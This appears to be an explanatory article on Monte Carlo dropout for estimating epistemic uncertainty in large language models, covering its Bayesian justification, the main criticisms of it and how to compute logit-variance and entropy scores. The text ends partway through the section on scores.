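# Monte Carlo dropout as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty in large language models

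## Dropout, logits and two kinds of uncertainty

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates how far to trust a neural network's prediction. The user runs the same input through the network several times, switching off a different random set of its internal units each time, and looks at how much the outputs disagree. The more they disagree, the less firmly training is taken to have settled the answer. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed this interpretation in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* for networks far smaller than today's. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, which are networks that continue a piece of text. It is attractive there because a language model is more likely to fabricate content where it lacks knowledge, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

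### From text to logits to probabilities

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The numbers that the units in each layer output are called activations, and the numbers that multiply them, which are fixed after training, are called weights. The last layer produces a vector that represents the text so far. The model multiplies this vector by a large matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit.

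Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two candidate answers, the probabilities therefore depend only on the logit margin, the difference between the two logits. A margin of 0 gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 2 gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

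To write text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and repeats until the model produces an end marker. Kang and colleagues give this as a reason why uncertainty is harder to define for a language model than for an ordinary classifier. A classifier has one distribution over a fixed set of labels, while a language model has a new distribution at every step and practically no limit on the answers it might give. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the difficulty because one only has to look at the logits of a few answer letters at a single position.

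### Dropout in training, and after it

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit noise in its training data. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, set a random selection of activations to zero for each training example, so that no unit could rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the best comparable networks without dropout misclassified 1.60 percent of the test images. A first version with dropout misclassified 1.35 percent, and further refinements reduced the error to below 1 percent.

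The dropout rate p is the probability that a unit is dropped, and the dropout mask is the particular set of units dropped at one time. (Srivastava and colleagues, like Gal and Ghahramani, use p for the probability of *keeping* a unit, so their formulas need converting.) Zeroing some units weakens the signal that reaches the next layer, and a rescaling step compensates. The *Dropout* module in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, multiplies the surviving activations by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.1, an activation of 0.9 becomes 0 with probability 0.1 and 1.0 with probability 0.9, so its average is still 0.9. Srivastava and colleagues mostly made the equivalent correction after training, by shrinking the weights.

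Developers normally switch dropout off after training. Users usually want the same input to give the same prediction, and one pass through the full network closely approximates the average over all the thinned networks that dropout can produce. Computing that average exactly is infeasible because a network with n units has 2ⁿ possible masks. Srivastava and colleagues compared the single full pass on MNIST with averaging predictions over randomly drawn masks. Averaging took about 50 passes to do as well as the full pass, and more passes helped very little, so random passes seem to waste computation if one only wants the prediction.

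In MC dropout, Gal and Ghahramani leave dropout on after training and run the same input through the network T times, each time with a fresh mask. Each run is called a stochastic pass, and the learned weights do not change between passes. The average of the T outputs is the prediction, and the disagreement among them is the estimate of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani justify this estimate with a Bayesian argument, in which each mask acts roughly as a draw from the range of networks consistent with the training data. Other researchers have contested that argument.

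### Two reasons for a spread-out prediction

A language model can spread its probability over many answers for different reasons. If asked for the birth year of a minor seventeenth-century organist, it may spread its probability over a dozen years because the training text hardly mentions him. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and would shrink with more data. If the same model is asked to name a fruit, its probability may be just as spread out because apple, pear and mango are all good answers, and more data would not make one of them the right one. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the outcome itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, where nothing a model could learn would let it predict heads with a probability better than one half.

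Anyone who wants to catch wrong answers needs to tell these apart, since a spread-out prediction about fruit is no warning of anything. A single softmax output cannot do it. Take a prompt about the next toss of a fair coin and a yes-or-no question about the organist, and suppose that the model gives each of the two possible answers a probability of 0.5 in both cases. The two outputs are identical, and so is anything one could calculate from them, including the entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. Now suppose that four stochastic passes give the following probabilities (the numbers are invented):

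| Prompt | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: "heads" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Organist: "yes" | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The coin and organist questions produce the same average probabilities, but their individual passes differ. On the coin, every thinned network gives even odds, as it should if all of them have learned that the coin is fair. On the organist, each thinned network strongly favors one answer, but the favored answer varies between networks, which suggests that training did not determine it. Most scores that researchers compute from MC dropout measure how much the passes disagree.

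A confident softmax output can also be unreliable. Gal and Ghahramani describe a two-class problem in which a test point lies far from all the training data. The fitted curve, extended that far, puts the point in class 1 with probability 1. But many other curves would also have fitted the training data, and a prediction that takes them into account is much less certain. Softmax converts logits into probabilities without accounting for how well the training data determined those logits.

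The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of models and the inputs available to them. For example, a coin toss is pure chance to a model that sees only a sentence about it, but a model with film of the coin leaving the hand could learn to predict part of the outcome. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) goes further and calls the division too crude for language models, while granting that it may be an important conceptual foundation. That seems right, because a question like "What caused the First World War?" has many good answers and also parts that a given model may not have learned, and nobody has a clean way to say how much of the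 spread in the model's answers comes from each.

### Varying the output and varying the model

Even without dropout, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because the software usually draws each token at random from the softmax distribution. This variation is easy to mistake for the kind that dropout produces. Before drawing a token, the software divides every logit by a constant called the temperature (written τ here, since T is the number of passes). In the three-token example above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.51. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) illustrates the effect with a question about the capital of Scotland, where chance in the decoding alone might turn one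 correct sentence into another, or even into "Glasgow".

All of these answers come from one fixed set of weights, so the logits for the first token are the same each time a given prompt is run. Sampling only draws from the distribution those logits define. In a thousand samples of each, about half the answers to the coin prompt will be heads and about half the answers to the organist question will be yes. These frequencies only approximate the 0.5 already in the softmax output, so they don't help distinguish the two cases.

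Sampling is still useful when answers run to a sentence or more, because nobody can list every possible output, and drawing a few and comparing their meanings is a practical way to see how spread out they are. But the result depends on the temperature. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, tested one such method on Falcon-40B and found that it worked best at a temperature of 0.6 on general-knowledge questions and 0.3 on arithmetic problems. They propose using a different temperature for each answer. This is not a form of MC dropout, because the network that computes the logits never changes. A new temperature does change the output probabilities, and *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* treats it as, in effect, a new language model. But the change only scales all the logits by one known factor, and it carries no information about which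 answers the training data left open.

A dropout mask acts before sampling, inside the network, so the logits change from pass to pass. A user can see this change without sampling any text by comparing the logits from repeated passes over the same prompt, where any difference comes from the masks alone. If the user also samples at a non-zero temperature, differences in the text can come from either the masks or the sampling. In longer answers, once two passes have picked different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and their later logits are no longer directly comparable.

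### Ensembles, adapters and the measures of success

Deep ensembles are another way to obtain several versions of a network. Developers train several networks separately, from different random starting weights, and average their predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty estimates in deep learning, which makes them the natural comparison for MC dropout. However, they take a lot of compute, because each network needs its own training run and an ensemble commonly has five.

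An ensemble of large language models has far fewer weights to train and store if its members are LoRA adapters on one shared model. A LoRA adapter is a small pair of low-rank matrices that developers train on top of a model's frozen weights during fine-tuning, the further training that fits a general model to a task. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 pair for the same matrix holds 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. An ensemble of adapters is probably less varied than one of separate models, though, because its members share nearly all their weights.

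Comparing these methods takes more than one measure, because a score can rank answers well and still give inaccurate probabilities. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

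A model is well calibrated if the probability it assigns to its answers, its confidence, matches how often they are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 45 of the 60 right, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. It gets 26 of the 40 right, an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

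ECE is easy to interpret but can be misleading. It changes with the choice of bins, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, and a model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70 percent of the time has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong (its AUROC is 0.5). It is harder to get a good negative log likelihood (NLL) this way. NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over questions. A probability of 0.9 on the correct answer gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can greatly increase the average.

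The simplest fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, as in text sampling. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) distinguishes the two uses. In sampling, a user sets the temperature by hand to make text more or less varied. In calibration, a developer fits it to held-out questions with known answers, usually by minimising the NLL. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5 to 1.3 percent without changing any predicted labels. Since temperature scaling takes one constant and no extra passes, a calibration gain from MC dropout means little until someone has compared the two methods. However, temperature scaling cannot show which kind of uncertainty is involved. Dividing two equal logits by the same constant leaves them equal, so the coin and the organist both remain at 0.5.

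## Reading dropout as a sample from a posterior, and the case against it

Any random noise inside a network will make repeated passes disagree. The disagreement can distinguish epistemic uncertainty from randomness in the outcome itself only if dropout varies the network where the training data left its weights undetermined. Gal and Ghahramani argue that it does, because training with dropout amounts to fitting a distribution that approximates the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data. Their critics mostly dispute how good that approximation is.

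### From the posterior to the dropout loss

A Bayesian treats the weights of a network, written ω, as unknown quantities. A prior distribution p(ω) says which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Given training inputs X and outputs Y, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

p(ω | X, Y) = p(Y | X, ω) p(ω) / p(Y | X)

To predict the output y* for a new input x*, one averages the predictions of all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

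p(y* | x*, X, Y) = ∫ p(y* | x*, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

When the data determine the answer, all the weight settings that still have appreciable probability produce the same one. Otherwise their answers differ, as the answers from the four passes on the organist did.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size, because the denominator p(Y | X) is itself an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Gal and Ghahramani therefore turn to variational inference, which means choosing a family of simpler distributions q(ω) and searching it for the member closest to the posterior. (Formally, they approximate a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts probabilities on functions directly. Gal and Ghahramani note in their appendix that the argument also works for a Bayesian neural network, which is a network with a prior on its weights, and that version is easier to follow.)

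Their family comes from dropout itself. For each layer i, take a matrix Mᵢ and draw the layer's weights as

Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), where each zᵢⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p

The diagonal matrix sets random columns of Mᵢ to zero. Column j holds the weights that multiply unit j of the layer below, so zeroing the column has the same effect as dropping the unit. A draw from q is therefore the network under one dropout mask. Fitting can change the entries of Mᵢ but not p, which the user sets in advance.

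The distance between q and the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log q minus the log of the other distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = −E_q[log p(Y | X, ω)] + KL(q ‖ prior) + log p(Y | X)

where E_q means the average over draws from q. The intractable quantity now stands alone in the last term, which does not depend on q, so minimising the first two terms is enough. The first is small when the masked networks fit the data. The second grows as q moves away from the prior.

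The first term still calls for an average over all masks for every training example. Gal and Ghahramani replace that average with the loss under one randomly drawn mask per example. This estimate is noisy but unbiased, and an ordinary training step with dropout already computes it. For the second term, they take a Gaussian prior with variance 1/l², where l is a length-scale that the user chooses, and derive an approximation of (1 − p)l²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of Mᵢ. This is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Dividing everything by the number of training examples N and by the precision τ (the inverse of the variance of the noise in the outputs) gives

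(1/N) Σₙ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ‖², with λ = (1 − p)l² / (2Nτ)

plus a similar penalty on the biases, the constants that each layer adds. That is the usual dropout objective with weight decay. On this argument, anyone who has trained a network this way has already fitted q, whether or not they had Bayes in mind.

### The predictive mean and variance

With q in place of the posterior, the integral for a new input becomes an average over masks, which T stochastic passes can estimate. For a network with a single numerical output ŷₜ in pass t:

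mean ≈ (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean²

The last two terms of the variance are the sample variance of the passes, which represents the epistemic uncertainty. The term 1/τ is the noise variance assumed for every observation. Rearranging the expression for λ gives τ = (1 − p)l² / (2Nλ). For instance, with 1,000 training examples, a dropout rate of 0.1, a length-scale of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, τ is 4.5 and 1/τ is about 0.22. If the passes have a variance of 0.05 on one input and 0.50 on another, the total variances are about 0.27 and 0.72. Because 1/τ adds the same amount to both, it widens the error bars without changing which input has the higher estimated uncertainty.

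For classification, Gal and Ghahramani set τ to 1 in the loss and add no noise to the logits. The variance estimate for a logit is then just its variance across passes, which is the theoretical basis for using logit variance.

### What has to hold

Gal and Ghahramani offer the method for existing networks "trained with dropout", and the derivation depends on that condition. Minimising the objective brings q towards the posterior by choosing matrices Mᵢ whose masked versions fit the data. If developers trained the weights with every unit present, training never evaluated a masked network. Switching dropout on afterwards produces damaged versions of the trained network, and the derivation gives no reason to expect their distribution to match the posterior. This is a serious limitation for language models trained without dropout. It also applies, less severely, to a model trained at one dropout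 rate and run at another.

The derivation also assumes dropout before every weight layer. Gal and Ghahramani say that using it before only some layers gives those layers a Bayesian treatment and leaves the rest with single best estimates. They acknowledge that practitioners rarely used it everywhere, because standard dropout seemed to make some architectures perform worse. Even when all these conditions hold, the result is only the best member of the family q, which may still be a poor match for the posterior.

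### The variance of a single layer

The simplest case shows what dropout variance actually measures. Take one linear output, such as a logit, that sums the products of inputs xⱼ and weights wⱼ. With the usual rescaling, which *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) also assumes, the output under dropout is

f = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ · mⱼ/(1 − p)

where mⱼ is 1 for a kept unit and 0 for a dropped one. The variance of mⱼ is p(1 − p). Dividing mⱼ by 1 − p divides its variance by (1 − p)², which leaves p/(1 − p). Since the mask treats each unit independently, the variances add up:

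Var(f) = p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ (wⱼxⱼ)²

The factor in front is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.25 at 0.2 and 1 at 0.5. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) uses the same factor as the variance of the Gaussian noise that can replace dropout.

Suppose that three products, 3, −2 and 1, add up to an output of 2. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the variance is 0.11 × (9 + 4 + 1), or about 1.56. If the products are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the output is still 2 but the variance is only 0.17. So an output varies much more when large terms cancel out than when small terms of the same sign add up. The higher variance could plausibly be a sign of conflicting evidence inside the network. But variance also grows with the size of the activations. Doubling every input doubles the output and quadruples the variance, even if the network's knowledge about the question hasn't changed.

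The formula also doesn't include the number of training examples. Data can affect the variance through the trained weights and the activations they produce, but the variance need not shrink as evidence accumulates. In a deep network, the formula covers only the effect of the last mask, because earlier masks also change the inputs xⱼ. But it is exact for a single layer, and several of the objections follow from it.

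### More data, same spread

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the dropout distribution need not. They show that duplicating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises the average loss over examples and masks plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every example does not change that average, so the same weights remain optimal, and the dropout rate is also unchanged. A Bayesian who treated the copies as independent observations would instead become more confident.

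Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it does hold the weight decay λ fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation makes λ proportional to 1/N. A user who follows the derivation should therefore halve the weight decay when the dataset doubles. This changes the optimal weights, but only by weakening the pull towards zero. The dropout distribution still fails as a posterior because its spread comes from the dropout rate, which does not change.

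Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network of d units that estimates the mean of a quantity. All the units end up with the same weight, so the one-layer formula fixes the ratio of the standard deviation to the predicted mean at √(p/((1 − p)d)). With 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation is 3.3 percent of the prediction whether the network has seen ten observations or ten million. They also consider an agent that chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one slightly better than the other, by drawing a random estimate of each machine's payout and playing the one with the higher estimate. With a reasonable posterior, the agent soon settles on the better machine, and its total losses grow only logarithmically with the number of plays. With dropout, some fixed chance of a misleading mask always remains, so the losses grow in proportion to the number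 of plays. The dropout distribution of a small nonlinear network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, also did not narrow as they gave it more data.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, tested a similar linear network with 500 weights. It learned to predict a constant from 3,200 noisy observations with a mean of 10. The observations had a standard deviation of 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other. For K equal products that add up to a target ȳ, the dropout variance is approximately p/(1 − p) × ȳ²/K, which depends on the dropout rate, the width of the network and the square of the target. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the variance of a standard Bayesian estimate of the mean with a vague prior and known noise, which is the noise variance divided by 3,200.

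| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of data | Dropout variance, predicted | Dropout variance, measured | Variance of Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.03 |

Noisier data should make the mean harder to estimate, and the Bayesian variance is a hundred times larger on the noisier dataset. The measured dropout variance rises by less than a third, which Verdoja and Kyrki attribute to sampling noise. Changing the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 affects the dropout variance much more, although it adds no information about the world.

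Verdoja and Kyrki then trained a small nonlinear network on 32,000 points. When the target was a noisy constant and the last layer had a bias, training drove the weights to zero and the bias to the constant. The dropout variance disappeared because the masked units no longer contributed to the output. Without the bias, the variance was the same at every input and larger at the higher dropout rate. When the target function varied, the dropout uncertainty rose and fell with the size of the output. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest keeping dropout away from the final layer when outputs vary widely, since nonlinear layers after the last mask can reduce this effect.

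Some evidence counts against the critics. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The uncertainties differed at first but were almost indistinguishable once training converged. Training can apparently adjust the weights to compensate for the dropout rate in some networks. The critics have shown that it is not guaranteed to do so, and that it cannot do so in the simplest networks.

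### Point masses and an arbitrary rate

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of the dropout distribution, which places all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, one for each mask. They fitted a curve built from ten bump-shaped functions, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible masks. None of the resulting curves was the true one, so the true curve had zero probability. The true posterior, which they could calculate in this example, was a single Gaussian. The dropout distribution consisted of 1,024 spikes, each produced by setting some entries of the same fitted weight vector to zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that the spikes are an artefact of the design and are unrelated to the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

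The zero probability is a weaker objection than it sounds, because an ensemble of five networks is also a finite set of points that almost certainly misses the truth, and ensembles are the standard for judging other methods. It matters more whether the points spread out in the right directions. Independently trained networks can differ wherever the data permit, but the networks dropout samples differ only in which weights are set to zero, which is a much more restrictive way to represent ignorance.

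Le Folgoc and colleagues also point out that users choose the dropout rate by hand, often to maximise accuracy. At a rate of 0 the distribution collapses to a single network, and at a rate of 1 it puts all its mass on a network whose weights are zero. By choosing a rate in between, users can get any amount of uncertainty they want. Le Folgoc and colleagues propose a different interpretation, in which dropout changes the model by adding a prior belief that many weights are zero. In this interpretation, training finds one best set of weights, while the masks that generate the uncertainty are drawn from the prior and don't depend on the data.

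The point masses also cause a technical problem for the derivation. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, show that the KL divergence between such a distribution and the true posterior is undefined, because each assigns zero probability to the places where the other puts its mass. Gal and Ghahramani address a form of this problem in their appendix. They replace the point masses with narrow Gaussians around the zeroed and unzeroed weights, but the KL term goes to infinity as the width of these Gaussians goes to zero. They therefore stop at a width so small that a computer would treat the noise as zero, which turns the diverging term into a large constant. Hron and colleagues prove that this remedy and a related one are special cases of a well-defined limit, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. The dropout objective therefore minimises a well-defined quantity,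 but its optimum is no longer the closest distribution to the posterior in the ordinary sense.

### Learning the rate, and doing without the posterior

The most direct reply to these objections is to learn the dropout rate from the data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept much of the criticism. They write that if the rate is fixed, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. They call this a "degeneracy" and say that the rate should fall towards zero as the amount of data grows.

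To learn the rate, they return to the variational objective and restore a term that can be left out when p is constant. For a layer with K input units, the KL term becomes proportional to

(1 − p)l²/2 · ‖M‖² − K·H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy of a single mask entry and is largest at p = 0.5. Minimising the objective therefore pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5, and more strongly in wide layers. But the objective divides the whole KL term by N, so this push weakens as the dataset grows, and fitting the data drives the rate down. Duplicating the dataset now changes the answer. Training follows gradients, and a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient with respect to p, so Gal and colleagues replace the mask with a smooth approximation whose values lie between 0 and 1, mostly near the ends.

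They tested the method on a straight line with added noise, using between 10 and 10,000 points and a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned rates started near 0.5 in every layer and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with the most data. Epistemic uncertainty declined as the data grew, and the estimate of the noise approached its true value. The rates moved in the right direction, but only modestly. Their fall divides the factor p/(1 − p) by between 1.5 and 4, while the posterior variance of a fitted line would shrink about a thousandfold over the same range of data sizes. Any further reduction in uncertainty had to come from the weights. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation in the limit, but note that it guarantees neither how fast this happens nor how large the remaining error is. It also requires training, so it doesn't help someone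 who wants to keep a finished model's weights unchanged.

Another defence is that the dropout score can be useful even if it doesn't come from a posterior. Gal and Ghahramani say that dropout uncertainty is not calibrated and can grow with the magnitude of the data, so they suggest comparing each value with others from the same model. A standard deviation of 5 indicates high uncertainty if nearly all the other points have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low uncertainty if theirs are between 10 and 15. Ranking answers this way is enough for catching wrong ones, and AUROC measures only the quality of the ranking.

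Gaussian dropout, a variant that multiplies activations by continuous noise, provides a precedent. Its Bayesian justification uses a prior proportional to 1/|w| for each weight w. Hron and colleagues prove that this prior generally leads to no valid posterior for the method to approximate, because the probabilities add up to infinity. But they argue that the training objective avoids the worst of this problem and that the algorithm may still do well on accuracy and other measures.

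MC dropout had some early successes of this practical kind. Gal and Ghahramani obtained a higher average test log-likelihood than two specialised Bayesian methods on all ten regression datasets they tried. Some of that advantage may be due to the precision τ, which they tuned on validation data. But the masks also contributed, since the log-likelihood on the Boston housing data fell from −2.46 to −2.59 when they set the dropout rate to zero. They also ran 100 passes on each of twelve increasingly rotated images of a handwritten 1. The network classified the sixth and seventh images as a 5, but the logits of the competing digits overlapped widely across passes, which would have been a good reason to ask a person.

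This defence seems sound to me as far as it goes, but it changes what users are entitled to assume.

A true posterior would, by definition, be wide where data are missing. A score that has only been found to work in practice needs testing on each kind of question, because good results on one kind are weak evidence that it will work on another.

### A gap in the data

An epistemic score should be most useful where data are missing, and theory gives a reason to worry about dropout there. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong and Burt, 2019) proves a limit for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. In some simple cases, MC dropout on these networks cannot be much more uncertain between two well-separated regions of input space than inside them.

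The one-layer formula shows why, at least when dropout acts only on the hidden units. As the input moves along a line, each hidden unit's activation either stays at zero and then rises steadily, or falls steadily to zero and stays there. The square of this activation is convex, and the dropout variance is a weighted sum of such squares, so the variance inside a gap can never exceed the higher of its values at the two edges. If the variance is low at both edges, it must also be low in between, whatever the function does there. Foong and Burt present strong evidence that exact Bayesian inference does not have this defect. They also prove that deeper networks can in principle represent uncertainty flexibly, but find that similar failures can persist in practice.

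Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for the problem in networks with two hidden layers. They generated data from a wavy curve with known noise, using inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 but none between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted 15, 50 or 150 points with MC dropout at a rate of 0.15, a Gaussian process, and a Bayesian neural network whose posterior they sampled by a slower and more faithful method.

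All three methods fitted the curve better with more data points. The 95 percent intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network were narrow near the data and widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout interval had nearly the same width everywhere, and was sometimes narrower in regions without data than in regions with data. When Djupskås and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout interval widened by about the same amount inside and outside the gap. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout variance was again constant, although the predictions in the hole were badly wrong.

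These results seem to conflict with Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, in which dropout uncertainty increased for inputs far beyond the data. But that increase occurred in ReLU networks, while the uncertainty stayed bounded in networks with tanh units, whose outputs cannot exceed 1. The one-layer formula suggests that this is because ReLU activations can keep growing as an input moves further out, and the variance grows with them whether or not there are data nearby. Activations don't grow this way in a gap in the middle of the range, so the increase outside the range is weak evidence that dropout detects missing data.

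Djupskås and colleagues improved the intervals by training the dropout network several times from different random starting weights and combining the predictions. The networks' predictions were similar near the data and diverged in the gap, so the combined interval widened there, much as the Bayesian ones had. The improvement seems to come from the ensemble rather than from dropout, because the shape came even closer to the Bayesian one when they left dropout out of training. The method also requires several training runs, which MC dropout was supposed to avoid.

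The networks in the one-dimensional tests had 32 units in each hidden layer and roughly 1,200 weights and biases in total. The Bayesian network used tanh units and the dropout network used ReLU units, so differences in their results may also reflect the choice of units, not just the method of inference. The dropout rate was also fixed. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject Monte Carlo dropout. A language model has billions of weights and no obvious equivalent of a gap on a line, so only tests on language models can show whether the same failure occurs there. The small experiments do show that dropout can miss a gap that other methods find, even in a simple problem.

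### What the weights leave out

Even a perfect posterior over weights would cover only part of what a language model may not know. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, argue that epistemic uncertainty should include anything that further information could resolve. A user's request may be ambiguous, a document may be missing from the prompt, or the wording of the prompt and its worked examples may steer the model in a particular direction. For a prompt X, an answer Y and some additional context C, they measure the reducible part as

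H[P(Y | X)] − E_C H[P(Y | X, C)]

which is the entropy of the answer before the context arrives, minus its average entropy afterwards.

Suppose two organists had the same name, one born in 1620 and the other in 1680, and a user asks whether the organist was born before 1650. A model that knows of both men may give yes and no a probability of 0.5 each under every dropout mask. Because the passes agree, MC dropout treats the uncertainty as aleatoric, as it would for a coin toss. Specifying which organist the user meant would reduce the entropy from one bit to zero, but MC dropout cannot detect this because it varies the weights and not the prompt.

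Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would vary each possible source of uncertainty, such as the weights to find gaps in the model's knowledge and the clarifications to find ambiguity in the question. They acknowledge a drawback: someone has to think of each source in advance and obtain the clarifications, documents or alternative prompts to test it.

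## Computing logit variance and related scores from repeated passes

The scores are computed the same way whether or not the masks represent a posterior. The simplest case is a question that a single token can answer, such as a multiple-choice question with options A and B.

1. Fix the text. Every pass must read exactly the same prompt, and the user decides in advance which tokens count as answers. (Many vocabularies contain both "A" and "A" with a leading space, and the two have different logits.)
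2. Switch on dropout and nothing else. In PyTorch and similar libraries, training mode can also change how other layers behave. The safe order is to put the whole model into evaluation mode and then return only the dropout layers to training mode.
3. Run the prompt through the model T times, with a fresh mask each time.
4. Store the logits of the candidate answers from each pass, before applying any temperature or sampling. Probabilities can be worked out from logits, but not the other way round.
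5. Compute the scores from the stored numbers.

A few passes with the dropout rate set to 0 are a useful first check. The logits should agree except for rounding errors, and differences in variance between questions are not meaningful if they are smaller than the variance measured in this check.

*As If We've Met Before* (2025), which examines whether language models recognise files they have seen, narrows step 4 by applying softmax to only the logits of the tokens "0" and "1". Ignoring every other token is harmless if the model nearly always answers 0 or 1, but misleading if another token was more likely. Scores that cover the whole vocabulary require only running totals of the logits, their squares, the probabilities and the entropies, so there is no need to store every logit from every pass.

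### The scores and what they respond to

Write zₜ(y) for the logit of token y in pass t, and z̄(y) for its average over the passes. The logit variance is

Var z(y) = 1/(T − 1) · Σₜ (zₜ(y) − z̄(y))²

Dividing by T − 1 instead of T corrects for the fact that the average comes from the same passes. The variance of the probability uses the same formula, with the logit replaced by pₜ(y), the softmax probability of y in pass t. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) computes a score of this kind for networks that separate real astronomical events from image artefacts, but divides by T. With four passes, dividing by T − 1 gives a variance a third larger than dividing by T, so variances from different papers may not be directly comparable.

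Predictive entropy starts from the average probability p̄(y) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(y) and measures how spread out the averaged prediction is:

H(p̄) = −Σᵧ p̄(y) log p̄(y)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The BALD score, named after a method called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, subtracts the average entropy of the single passes:

BALD = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

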